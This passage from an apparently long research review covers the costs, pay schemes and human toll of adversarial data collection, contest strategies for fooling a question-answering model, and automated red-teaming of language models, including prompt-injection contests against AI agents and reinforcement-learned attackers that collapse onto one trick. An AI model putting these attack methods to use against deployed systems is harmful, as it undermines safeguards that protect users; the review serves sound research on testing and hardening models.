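| Kaushik and colleagues | about $50,000 over seven months | over 150,000 questions, a third of them standard, with pilots | $0.33 |
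| Wallace and colleagues | about twice the standard cost | writing and checking one example | – |
| Ganguli and colleagues | $7.50–$9.50 per five conversations | pay for most attackers, whether or not they succeeded | $1.50–$1.90 |

The ANLI times are averages, and some slow examples raise them. The medians were 125, 189 and 157 seconds. Neither the averages nor the medians include the verifiers' time.

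Checking and training workers can cost nearly as much as the writing. Bartolo and colleagues paid $2 for each task of up to five questions. If every task produced five questions, the writing cost $14,400, and almost half of the budget went to everything else.

The $0.33 and $0.75 in the table aren't comparable, because the first is the cost per question written and the second is the cost per question that fooled a model. Piece rates allow a fairer comparison. Kaushik and colleagues paid writers $0.75 for five questions, plus $0.15 for each one that fooled the model. On the passages they used for training, an average of 3.3 questions out of five fooled BERT, so a writer earned about $1.25 per passage. That is $0.38 per question if the researchers keep only the successes and $0.25 if they keep all five, compared with $0.15 for a standard question. Keeping the failed attempts is therefore cheaper,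 and in that study, models trained with them also did better on outside datasets.

### When is it worth paying double?

The twenty-round study allows a rough comparison at equal cost. If an adversarial round costs twice as much as a standard one, the same budget pays for half as many adversarial rounds.

| Budget | Standard data | Adversarial data, retrained target | Better buy |
|---|---|---|---|
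| 8 standard rounds | 8 rounds | 4 rounds | standard |
| 20 standard rounds | 20 rounds, about 79% accuracy | 10 rounds | probably adversarial |
| 40 standard rounds | 40 rounds (nobody collected these) | 20 rounds, 84.4% accuracy | probably adversarial |

With the smallest budget, standard data is clearly the better choice. It was still ahead when each group had written four rounds, so eight standard rounds should beat four adversarial ones unless the extra data does harm.

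With the middle budget, adversarial data is the better buy if ten rounds of it bring the model's accuracy above 79%. Wallace and colleagues show the accuracy after each round only on a graph, but they conclude from it that a few adversarial examples are better value than many standard ones, even at twice the price. With the largest budget, a model trained on standard data would have to gain another five points to match adversarial data, after its improvement had levelled off.

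The break-even point is probably between the first two rows. But the study used only ten passages, so eight standard rounds meant 440 statements about each passage. A project that collects a handful of examples on each of thousands of passages may never reach the break-even point.

Adversarial statements also probably cost more than twice as much as standard ones. Verification removed 37% of the adversarial statements and 30% of the standard ones. If the factor of two refers to statements before verification, each usable adversarial statement cost about 2.2 times as much as a usable standard one. Running and retraining a live target model adds to the cost.

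### How can writers game their pay?

A flat fee rewards speed, so writers earn the most by finding a quick trick and repeating it. Bartolo and colleagues paid $2 per task whichever model people faced, but a task took about nine minutes against BiDAF and twelve against BERT, so hourly pay fell from about $13 to $10.

**Pay that rises by round** compensates writers for the extra work in later rounds. A verified ANLI example took 78% longer in round two than in round one, so an unchanged fee per example would have cut hourly earnings by 44%. Nie and colleagues raised the pay instead. However, writers who expect a raise may save their best ideas for later.

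**A bonus for each model error** gives writers a reason to try harder, but only if it covers the extra time. At $15 an hour, a $0.15 bonus pays for 36 seconds of work. If more effort would raise the chance of success from 50% to 80%, the expected gain is 4.5 cents, which pays for 11 seconds. Many writers would earn more by quickly writing another question instead. This may be one reason the adversarial questions in the study by Kaushik and colleagues were only slightly harder for BERT than the standard ones.

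A larger bonus makes cheating more attractive, and ambiguous questions are an easy way to cheat. Suppose that a sound question fools the model 30% of the time and verifiers uphold 90% of those successes. An ambiguous question fools it 60% of the time, but verifiers uphold only 20%. The expected bonus is:

| | Sound question | Ambiguous question |
|---|---|---|
| $0.15 for any model error | 4.5 cents | 9 cents |
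| $0.15 for a verified error | 4.1 cents | 1.8 cents |

Paying the bonus only after a question is verified reverses which kind of question pays better. Wallace and colleagues did this, as did Nie and colleagues. Kaushik and colleagues instead tied the bonus to the model's error and relied on spot checks to deter careless work.

Only the money has to wait. Writers can still see the model's answer immediately, which they need in order to learn what fools it.

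Verification doesn't stop people from repeating a trick, because the hundredth example of it may be as valid as the first. Retraining the target model or switching between copies of it helps. Organisers can also reward variety directly, as the security contests and the Amazon contest did.

**Awarding points without money** gives writers little reason to cheat, but also little reason to spend longer on a hard example. Points still seem to have been enough for Dinan and colleagues, whose writers showed no sign of trying less hard in later rounds.

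The behaviour that prizes encourage depends on what the organisers count. If they rank people by success rate, as a 2022 contest did, contestants can take as long as they like and avoid anything that looks difficult.

### The 2022 contest to fool a question answering model

The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection asked each team to write 100 questions about short passages on Dynabench. The target was a fixed model that researchers had already hardened against adversarial questions. The team with the highest verified fooling rate would win.

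A group of linguists and computer scientists from the University of Texas at Austin came first. They began by listing things that might confuse a model, including negation, pronouns, dates, arithmetic and sentences that are hard to parse (Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022, *longhorns at DADC 2022*). They tried each on a small sample and used the most successful ones in their official entry.

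They also asked the model nonsensical questions to see how it responded when the passage didn't contain the answer. When they gave it a passage about Stephen Austin, a colonizer of Texas, and asked who had won a Golden Globe, it answered "Stephen Austin". It had apparently learned that a "who" question needs a person's name. To exploit this, the team looked for passages with several plausible answers of the right type and worded the question to suggest a wrong one.

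For example, according to one passage, wide belts of dust around stars have radii of over 50 astronomical units, while narrow ones have radii of 20 to 30 and fairly sharp edges. The question was how to classify a belt with a radius of 80 to 90 units and sharp edges. The correct answer is "wide", but the model answered "narrow", probably because the question repeats the passage's phrase about sharp boundaries.

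Kovatchev and colleagues reported a fooling rate of 62% before the organisers had finished validating the questions. Only a few of their strategies consistently worked more than half the time. Each passage took one to about ten people 5–10 minutes, and the team skipped some unpromising passages. They had the impression that larger groups did better, but they didn't count the extra labour.

Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) timed their own sessions for *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* and added together the time of everyone present. All three have postgraduate degrees in linguistics and language processing.

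| People in the session | Questions | Fooled the model | Labour per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 49 | 21 | 26 minutes |
| Two | 37 | 19 | 46 minutes |
| Three | 14 | 5 | 74 minutes |

Pairs succeeded slightly more often than people working alone, but at nearly twice the cost. The numbers are small, and the group didn't assign passages at random. Partners' individual predictions of which questions would work agreed only weakly to moderately, and the group suspects that pairs spent much of their time debating this. They still liked working in pairs because it was less tedious.

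These results also show a problem with the scoring. The writers considered another ten of the model's answers wrong, but the platform counted them as correct. One question asked what the film producer Eric Fellner was working on. The answer was "a sequel to Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy", but the model gave only the title of the first film. All four words of that title are in the reference answer, so the F1 score is 80%, far above the 40% threshold.

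The team exploited this weakness by asking for "full" answers, since the model tended to give short ones. If the model's answer lies entirely inside the writer's, precision is 1 and F1 = 2R / (1 + R), where R is the share of the writer's words that the model gave. F1 then falls below 40% when R is less than a quarter, so a writer can win by marking a span more than four times as long as the model's answer. That is fair if the short answer leaves out something essential, but the scoring rule also rewards padding, which verifiers would have to catch.

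The contest didn't reward natural questions either. One of the team's own questions began "Despite knowledge of which fact does Buffy still allow herself to pass". Romero Diaz and colleagues suggest scoring questions for naturalness as well.

### What does expertise buy?

Qualifications alone don't explain success in the contest. Both teams had training in linguistics, but one fooled the model 62% of the time, while the other fooled it 45% of the time, or 55% counting the ten misjudged answers. The winners' preparation may explain the gap. Practice also seems to help. When members of the second team worked alone, their success rate rose from zero in the first session to 61% in the fourth.

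Knowing the subject may matter as much for fooling a model as knowing about language. Romero Diaz and colleagues fooled the model on 11 of 17 questions about music, science and technology, which they knew well, but on only 14 of 40 about comics, sports and video games. They think the style of the passages may also have contributed, since lists of facts were harder to work with than narratives.

Experts are an expensive source of bulk training data. At 26 minutes per successful question, they would take about 4,300 hours to write 10,000, compared with about 1,000 hours at the rate of ANLI's second round. The targets and tasks were different, so this doesn't show that experts are slower than crowdworkers. But an expert's example would have to improve a model much more than a crowdworker's to justify the cost, and nobody seems to have measured whether it does. The case for using experts is stronger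 for tests, which need fewer examples, and for attacks that crowdworkers wouldn't know how to carry out or judge.

Pay varies widely. Ganguli and colleagues paid some of their attackers $20 an hour and estimate that the rest could earn at least $15. *Safe RLHF* (2023), a language-model safety project, reports an estimated average of $7.02 to $9.09 an hour for its crowdworkers, about two to two and a half times the local average. Mercor's undated advertisement for a contract *AI Safety Red Teamer* offers $70–$84 an hour to experienced people who can probe models on subjects such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and fraud. At that rate, 26 minutes of work would cost $30–$36.

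### What does the work do to people?

People who attack chatbots often have to invent harmful requests and then read the replies. Ganguli and colleagues warned their crowdworkers about this and let them choose topics they could tolerate. In surveys and informal feedback, the workers said they enjoyed the task and reported no significant negative emotions. That is encouraging, but people who disliked the work could stop doing it, so the feedback may underrepresent them.

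People who do this work as a job report more strain. In 2023, Zhang, Amores and colleagues surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or attacked AI systems, and interviewed 22 (*AURA*, 2024). Some described intrusive thoughts, constant wariness and moral injury, which is distress from acting against one's own values. One had to study white supremacist blogs to learn how their authors wrote. Being better at making a model produce harmful text could make people feel worse about themselves.

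Nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare on average, and most people slept fairly well. Sleep was worse among those with more hours of exposure a week (a correlation of 0.36) and those who worked longer without a break (0.43), though these correlations don't prove that exposure caused the poor sleep. Only nine of the 67 did red-teaming, too few to say much about that job. Those nine spent a median of 15 hours a week on such material, while most of the full sample spent 30–40. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) also found little research on the psychological effects, and argues that the need to imagine harm makes red-teaming different from moderation.

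*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) develops that argument. Moderators mostly look at harmful material, but red-teamers play the part of someone who wants it. Knowing that they are talking to a machine may not fully protect them. In a virtual-reality version of Milgram's obedience experiment, people showed signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a character they knew wasn't real. The effect was weaker when they communicated with the character only by text, which is closer to most red-teaming.

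Pendse and colleagues suggest borrowing safeguards from other professions. Actors use routines to step out of a role and talk about the experience afterwards. Red-teamers could do something similar, perhaps with a separate account used only for attacks. Managers could also vary red-teamers' assignments, as social work managers can do with caseloads. These ideas are plausible, but the paper reports no trials of them with red-teamers.

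Some ways of protecting workers would change the data. One worker in the study by Zhang and colleagues found a prepared list of prompts reassuring because "I didn't come up with this". But a person who only runs prepared prompts contributes no new attacks. Another worker said that becoming hardened to harmful content could cloud their judgement, which would make their labels less reliable.

The way people are paid can add to the strain. Many of the workers felt pressure to work long hours because employers measured their time or the volume they reviewed. A bonus for every harmful reply could create similar pressure. Paying by the hour, including breaks, avoids this but gives people less reason to look for difficult failures. No study covered here compares the two payment methods for harmful content.

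Support also varies between employers. All of the people Zhang and colleagues surveyed had access to professional help, though only five of the nine red-teamers had used it. The *Safe RLHF* project offered its workers regular meetings to relieve stress. But *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), which interviewed 17 people involved in red-teaming in China, found that most companies offered no formal psychological support.

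Much of the work fell to people with little authority. One red team had four part-time interns, and another had six junior testers facing 17 senior engineers. At one company, men who disliked checking AI-generated pornography moved to other work or left, and managers gradually gave the task to women, who they thought were less likely to quit.

Employers don't always want testers to succeed. Companies often brought in red teams just before release, when fixing a serious flaw would be expensive. One tester told Ren and colleagues that on the fifth day of testing, the boss hinted that the defenders should win. A bonus for verified errors would be of little use to a tester in that position.

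## Can language models do part of the adversary's work?

The word-suggestion tool in Ziegler and colleagues' injury project made attackers faster, but they still did the writing. Language models can do more. They can draft a question for a person to edit, or even run the whole attack.

### Suggesting questions to the writer

In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) gave question writers an assistant. When a writer highlighted an answer in a Wikipedia passage and clicked a button, the language model BART suggested a question. The writer could submit it, edit it, ask for another or ignore it. In some settings, the assistant also suggested the answer.

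The researchers tried three rules for choosing which suggestions to show first:

- **Likelihood:** the questions that BART rated most probable for that passage and answer.
- **Adversarial:** the questions on which the target model's answer had the lowest F1 score.
- **Uncertainty:** the questions on which the target was least confident.

The adversarial rule also favours faulty questions, since a question that doesn't fit its answer gets a low F1 score too. The researchers expected this and hoped writers would fix those questions.

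The researchers randomly assigned workers to 20 settings, collected 2,000 verified questions in each, and trained a separate ELECTRA model on each set. The table shows seven of the settings. In the last three, the assistant was trained on the questions in *Beat the AI*.

| Setting | Seconds per question | Verified fooling rate | Minutes per verified success | F1, *Beat the AI* test against RoBERTa | F1, outside datasets |
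|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no assistant | 57.2 | 0.6% | 192 | 21.1 | 52.0 |
| Standard, likelihood | 37.5 | 0.6% | 145 | 20.3 | 53.6 |
| Standard, adversarial suggestions | 55.6 | 4.0% | 29 | 20.0 | 54.3 |
| Adversarial, no assistant | 61.5 | 1.9% | 81 | 26.9 | 58.8 |
| Adversarial, adversarial suggestions | 63.9 | 6.3% | 21 | 28.1 | 56.7 |
| Adversarial, likelihood, answers suggested | 38.5 | 5.6% | 16 | 30.7 | 55.9 |
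| Adversarial, adversarial suggestions, answers suggested | 44.2 | 9.5% | 11 | 30.3 | 55.2 |

When writers were trying to fool the target model, likelihood suggestions that included answers cut the time per question by 37% and tripled the fooling rate. Adversarial suggestions that included answers raised the rate fivefold. On average, writers asked the assistant for less than one suggestion per question.

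Assistance had a mixed effect on training. Assisted data raised scores on the hardest *Beat the AI* test by up to four points, but none of the 15 assisted adversarial settings beat unassisted adversarial writing on the outside datasets, where the closest scored 58.4. The assistant seems to have helped most on questions like those it had learned from. A higher fooling rate is also not a sign of better training data. Standard writers with adversarial suggestions fooled the target twice as often as unassisted adversarial writers, but their questions trained a worse model.

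When writers had no assistance, adversarial writing beat standard writing by almost seven points on the outside datasets. Kaushik and colleagues, who used datasets from the same 2019 competition, had found adversarial questions no better than standard ones, and often worse. One possible reason for the difference is that the target model here was very hard to fool. Only about 37 of the 2,000 adversarial questions fooled it, so the training set consisted almost entirely of failed attempts, whereas Kaushik and colleagues got their worst results from training on only the questions that fooled the model. The training sets here were also small, and Bartolo and colleagues note that adversarial data tends to help more when there is little data.

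### Turning 30,000 questions into 300,000

That target was hard to fool partly because it had trained on machine-written questions. Bartolo, Thrush, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, had used the 30,000 human-written training questions from *Beat the AI* to produce about ten times as many. Their pipeline had four steps:

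1. Take a passage from SQuAD's training set.
2. Find likely answers. A model gives every span a probability p = σ(s · e / √d), where s and e are lists of d numbers that represent the span's first and last words.
3. Have BART write a question for each answer. It had trained on the 30,000 adversarial questions and 10,000 ordinary ones.
4. Have six question answering models, trained with different random seeds, answer each question. If at least five give the intended answer, keep the question. Otherwise, if at least two agree on an answer, use theirs as the new label. If no two agree, discard the question.

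The last step matters because the generator makes mistakes. In samples of 30 questions, 93% of those from this generator were sound, compared with only 70–77% when BART was trained on adversarial questions alone. Most of the faulty questions didn't match their answers.

A strict filter keeps only the questions that all six models answer as intended, but it removes hard questions as well as faulty ones. The researchers trained RoBERTa only on generated questions and tested it on the questions written to fool RoBERTa. It scored 32.8 F1 without filtering, 40.3 with the strict filter and 44.6 with relabelling. However, when several of the six models make the same mistake, relabelling makes that mistake the correct answer in the training data.

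Human-written questions still did better, at 54.2, so the researchers trained the final models on generated questions first and then on human ones. New crowdworkers then attacked four models. The researchers assigned workers to models at random, didn't tell them which model they faced, and paid $0.50 for each verified error. To keep prolific writers from dominating the results, they averaged the writers' individual fooling rates.

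| RoBERTa's training data | F1, test against RoBERTa | Average verified fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 26.4 | 20.7% |
| plus 30,000 human adversarial questions | 53.1 | 17.6% |
| plus 314,811 generated questions | 58.0 | 8.8% |
| plus 1.5 million more, on other passages | 57.8 | 12.3% |

The studies by Dinan and colleagues and by Wallace and colleagues did not include this comparison with a model trained only on standard data. Adversarial questions written by people doubled the model's score on the fixed test but made it only slightly harder for new people to fool. The generated questions added five points on the fixed test and halved the rate at which people fooled the model.

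Nobody attacked a model trained on questions from a generator that had seen only ordinary questions, though, so some of the improvement may come from having far more data. People also attacked only one trained copy of each model, so it is hard to say why adding another 1.5 million questions seemed to make the model easier to fool.

### Letting the model write and people correct

Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *WANLI*, had GPT-3 write NLI examples and crowdworkers label and correct them. Nobody tried to fool a model.

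WANLI started with the quarter of MNLI examples on which RoBERTa's confidence in the right label had fluctuated most during training. It grouped each one with four similar examples and asked GPT-3 for more of the same kind. From a group about complementary percentages, GPT-3 produced the context "1 percent of the seats were vacant" and the hypothesis "99 percent of the seats were occupied".

The researchers then kept the half of GPT-3's output for which RoBERTa's predictions had varied most. For each example, they calculated the standard deviation of each label's probability across successive stages of training and used the largest. This selects examples the model is uncertain about. When Stacey and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, selecting uncertain examples also worked better than selecting the model's errors.

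Two crowdworkers reviewed each of 118,724 examples, and 107,885 made it into the dataset. Only 3.5% of those contain a revision, so people contributed mainly labels. The low revision rate was partly deliberate, because workers who rewrote freely in early trials had reintroduced the familiar artifacts.

These are RoBERTa's accuracies after training on different datasets:

| Training data | Hand-built diagnostic test | HANS | BIG-Bench NLI | ANLI |
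|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 68.5 | 78.1 | 64.7 | 32.4 |
| ANLI | 65.7 | 80.6 | 77.1 | 55.2 |
| WANLI | 72.7 | 89.3 | 85.2 | 41.1 |
| ANLI and WANLI | 72.8 | 88.6 | 84.9 | 56.6 |

Models trained on WANLI scored seven to nine points higher than models trained on ANLI on the three outside tests, although ANLI has over 50% more examples. They also did better on three further tests than models trained on mixtures of MNLI and ANLI. The mixtures did better on FEVER, 72.3 to 70.1, but ANLI's later target models had themselves been trained on FEVER. On ANLI's own tests, training on WANLI did not work as well as training on adversarial examples.

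For anyone who wants a generally better NLI model, this result is a serious challenge to adversarial writing. But the two datasets also differ in their texts and in how the researchers chose examples, so the result doesn't show that the adversarial part of ANLI was at fault. Liu and colleagues couldn't afford to test each step of their method separately.

GPT-3 introduced its own clues to the labels. Chance is 33%, and a classifier that saw only the hypotheses scored 41.6% on WANLI and 49.6% on an equally large sample of MNLI. A classifier that saw only the contexts scored 42.9% on WANLI, but it couldn't beat chance on MNLI, because people wrote one hypothesis of each type for every context. GPT-3 was also bad at writing contradictions. A third of the examples it was asked to imitate were contradictions, but people gave that label to only 15% of what it wrote.

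### Models attacking models

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) replaced human question writers entirely with Gopher, a DeepMind language model. Gopher wrote half a million questions for a chatbot built on the same model, and a classifier flagged offensive replies to 18,444 of them, about 3.7%.

They then used reinforcement learning to make the attacker more effective, minimising

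loss = α × KL + (1 − α) × L

where L falls as the replies become more offensive, and KL measures how far the attacker has drifted from the original language model. With α at 0.3, over 40% of questions drew an offensive reply, but 78% of them contained the word "invisible", as in asking what someone would do if they were invisible. With α at 0.4, the questions were about as varied and as effective as the opening questions that people had written for Xu and colleagues' attack conversations.

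People and models still found different failures. About 36% of the human questions were offensive, compared with at most 19% of those from attackers trained by reinforcement learning and 2.3% of those from the untrained attacker. The models were therefore better suited to finding inoffensive questions that led to failures.

The classifier was trained on Xu and colleagues' human-labelled conversations, so its standard of harm still came from people. The attacker gets no reward for harm the classifier fails to recognise, and Perez and colleagues warn that whole types of failure could therefore go unnoticed. People also need to check automated edits of existing text, because Hauser and colleagues found that these often change the meaning. Cao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts*, kept an altered text in their Tibetan test set only if all three annotators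 found it acceptable.

### Who finds more?

Recent comparisons give strikingly different answers, largely because they count different things.

| Comparison | People | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Mulla and colleagues: challenges solved, per user | 47.6% | 69.5% |
| Nasr and colleagues: scenarios broken by anyone | 100% | 69% |
| Nasr and colleagues: scenarios broken by the best individual | 75% | 69% |
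| OpenAI's GPT-Red: scenarios broken | 13% | 84% |

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 security challenges. A session counted as automated if the user ran a program for at least some of the attempts, so people still chose the approach. Users decided whether to automate, and those who can write such a program are probably more skilled to begin with. Automated sessions averaged 473 attempts and manual ones eight. One program succeeded on its 614th try, with a small variation that few people would have had the patience to reach. A person solved another challenge in 12 tries by presenting the request as a game.

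*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared over 500 contest participants with an automated search in which one language model repeatedly rewrote attacks and another scored them. Both attacked AI agents with hidden instructions (prompt injections). At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted. The search ran only once per scenario, with up to 800 queries, while up to several hundred people tried each one, so the search might have done much better with repeated runs. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios, and the search beat two of them.

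By 2026, automated attackers were far stronger. OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, rewarding the attacker for successful exploits and the defending models for resisting them while still finishing their tasks (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In a rerun of a 2025 test, GPT-Red broke 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models*. Comparing that 13% with the 100% in the contest requires knowing how many people attacked each scenario and for how long.

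OpenAI also trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red. Over 90% of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked on an older GPT-5, but fewer than 23% worked on GPT-5.6. These results show that GPT-5.6 resists the attacker used in its training, but not whether it resists new human attackers.

People's main advantage has been finding new kinds of attack. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy in their search's output, and OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* reports that automated attackers tend to repeat known strategies or invent ones that don't work. That advantage may be shrinking, since OpenAI's *Hardening Atlas against prompt injection* reports that a later attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, can find novel and realistic attacks without help. Combining attack methods from people and machines also seems to work. In *AutoRedTeamer* (2025), an automated system succeeded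 75% of the time with methods devised by people, 78% with methods it proposed itself, and 82% with both.

### Does generated data lose variety?

Training an attacker to succeed tends to narrow the range of what it writes. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) followed three attackers through reinforcement learning. The average distance between attacks with the same goal, measured on numerical representations of the texts, fell from 0.22–0.24 to about 0.14, though the attackers still succeeded. The study did not count how many distinct strategies remained, so some of the drop may be in wording alone.

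Rewarding variety can counteract this. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), an attacker model earned extra reward for differing from a set of reference attacks. It did slightly worse on the kinds of goals it was trained on and better on unfamiliar ones. Training collapsed under some settings.

Prompts need to be effective as well as varied to train a good defence. Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts for each type of harmful behaviour and ranked them by how likely each was to make the undefended model give the harmful response. They trained one model on the top 16 for each behaviour and another on the bottom 16. When both models were equally willing to answer harmless requests, the first resisted 78% of attacks and the second 39%. A model trained on just one high-ranking prompt per behaviour resisted 46%.

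The researchers conclude that training attacks should resemble the natural requests that lead to harmful answers, because models learn little about real use from unlikely ones. That is plausible, and the generated prompts also worked on other models more often than computer-optimised ones did. But prompts were ranked by whether they worked, not by how natural they sounded, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of naturalness from that of effectiveness. In addition, the 78% figure was measured on attacks from the same generator.

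As is common with such defences, training on the generated attacks made the Llama model less helpful with harmless requests that sound dangerous. Its helpfulness score on a test of these requests fell from 66% to 46%.
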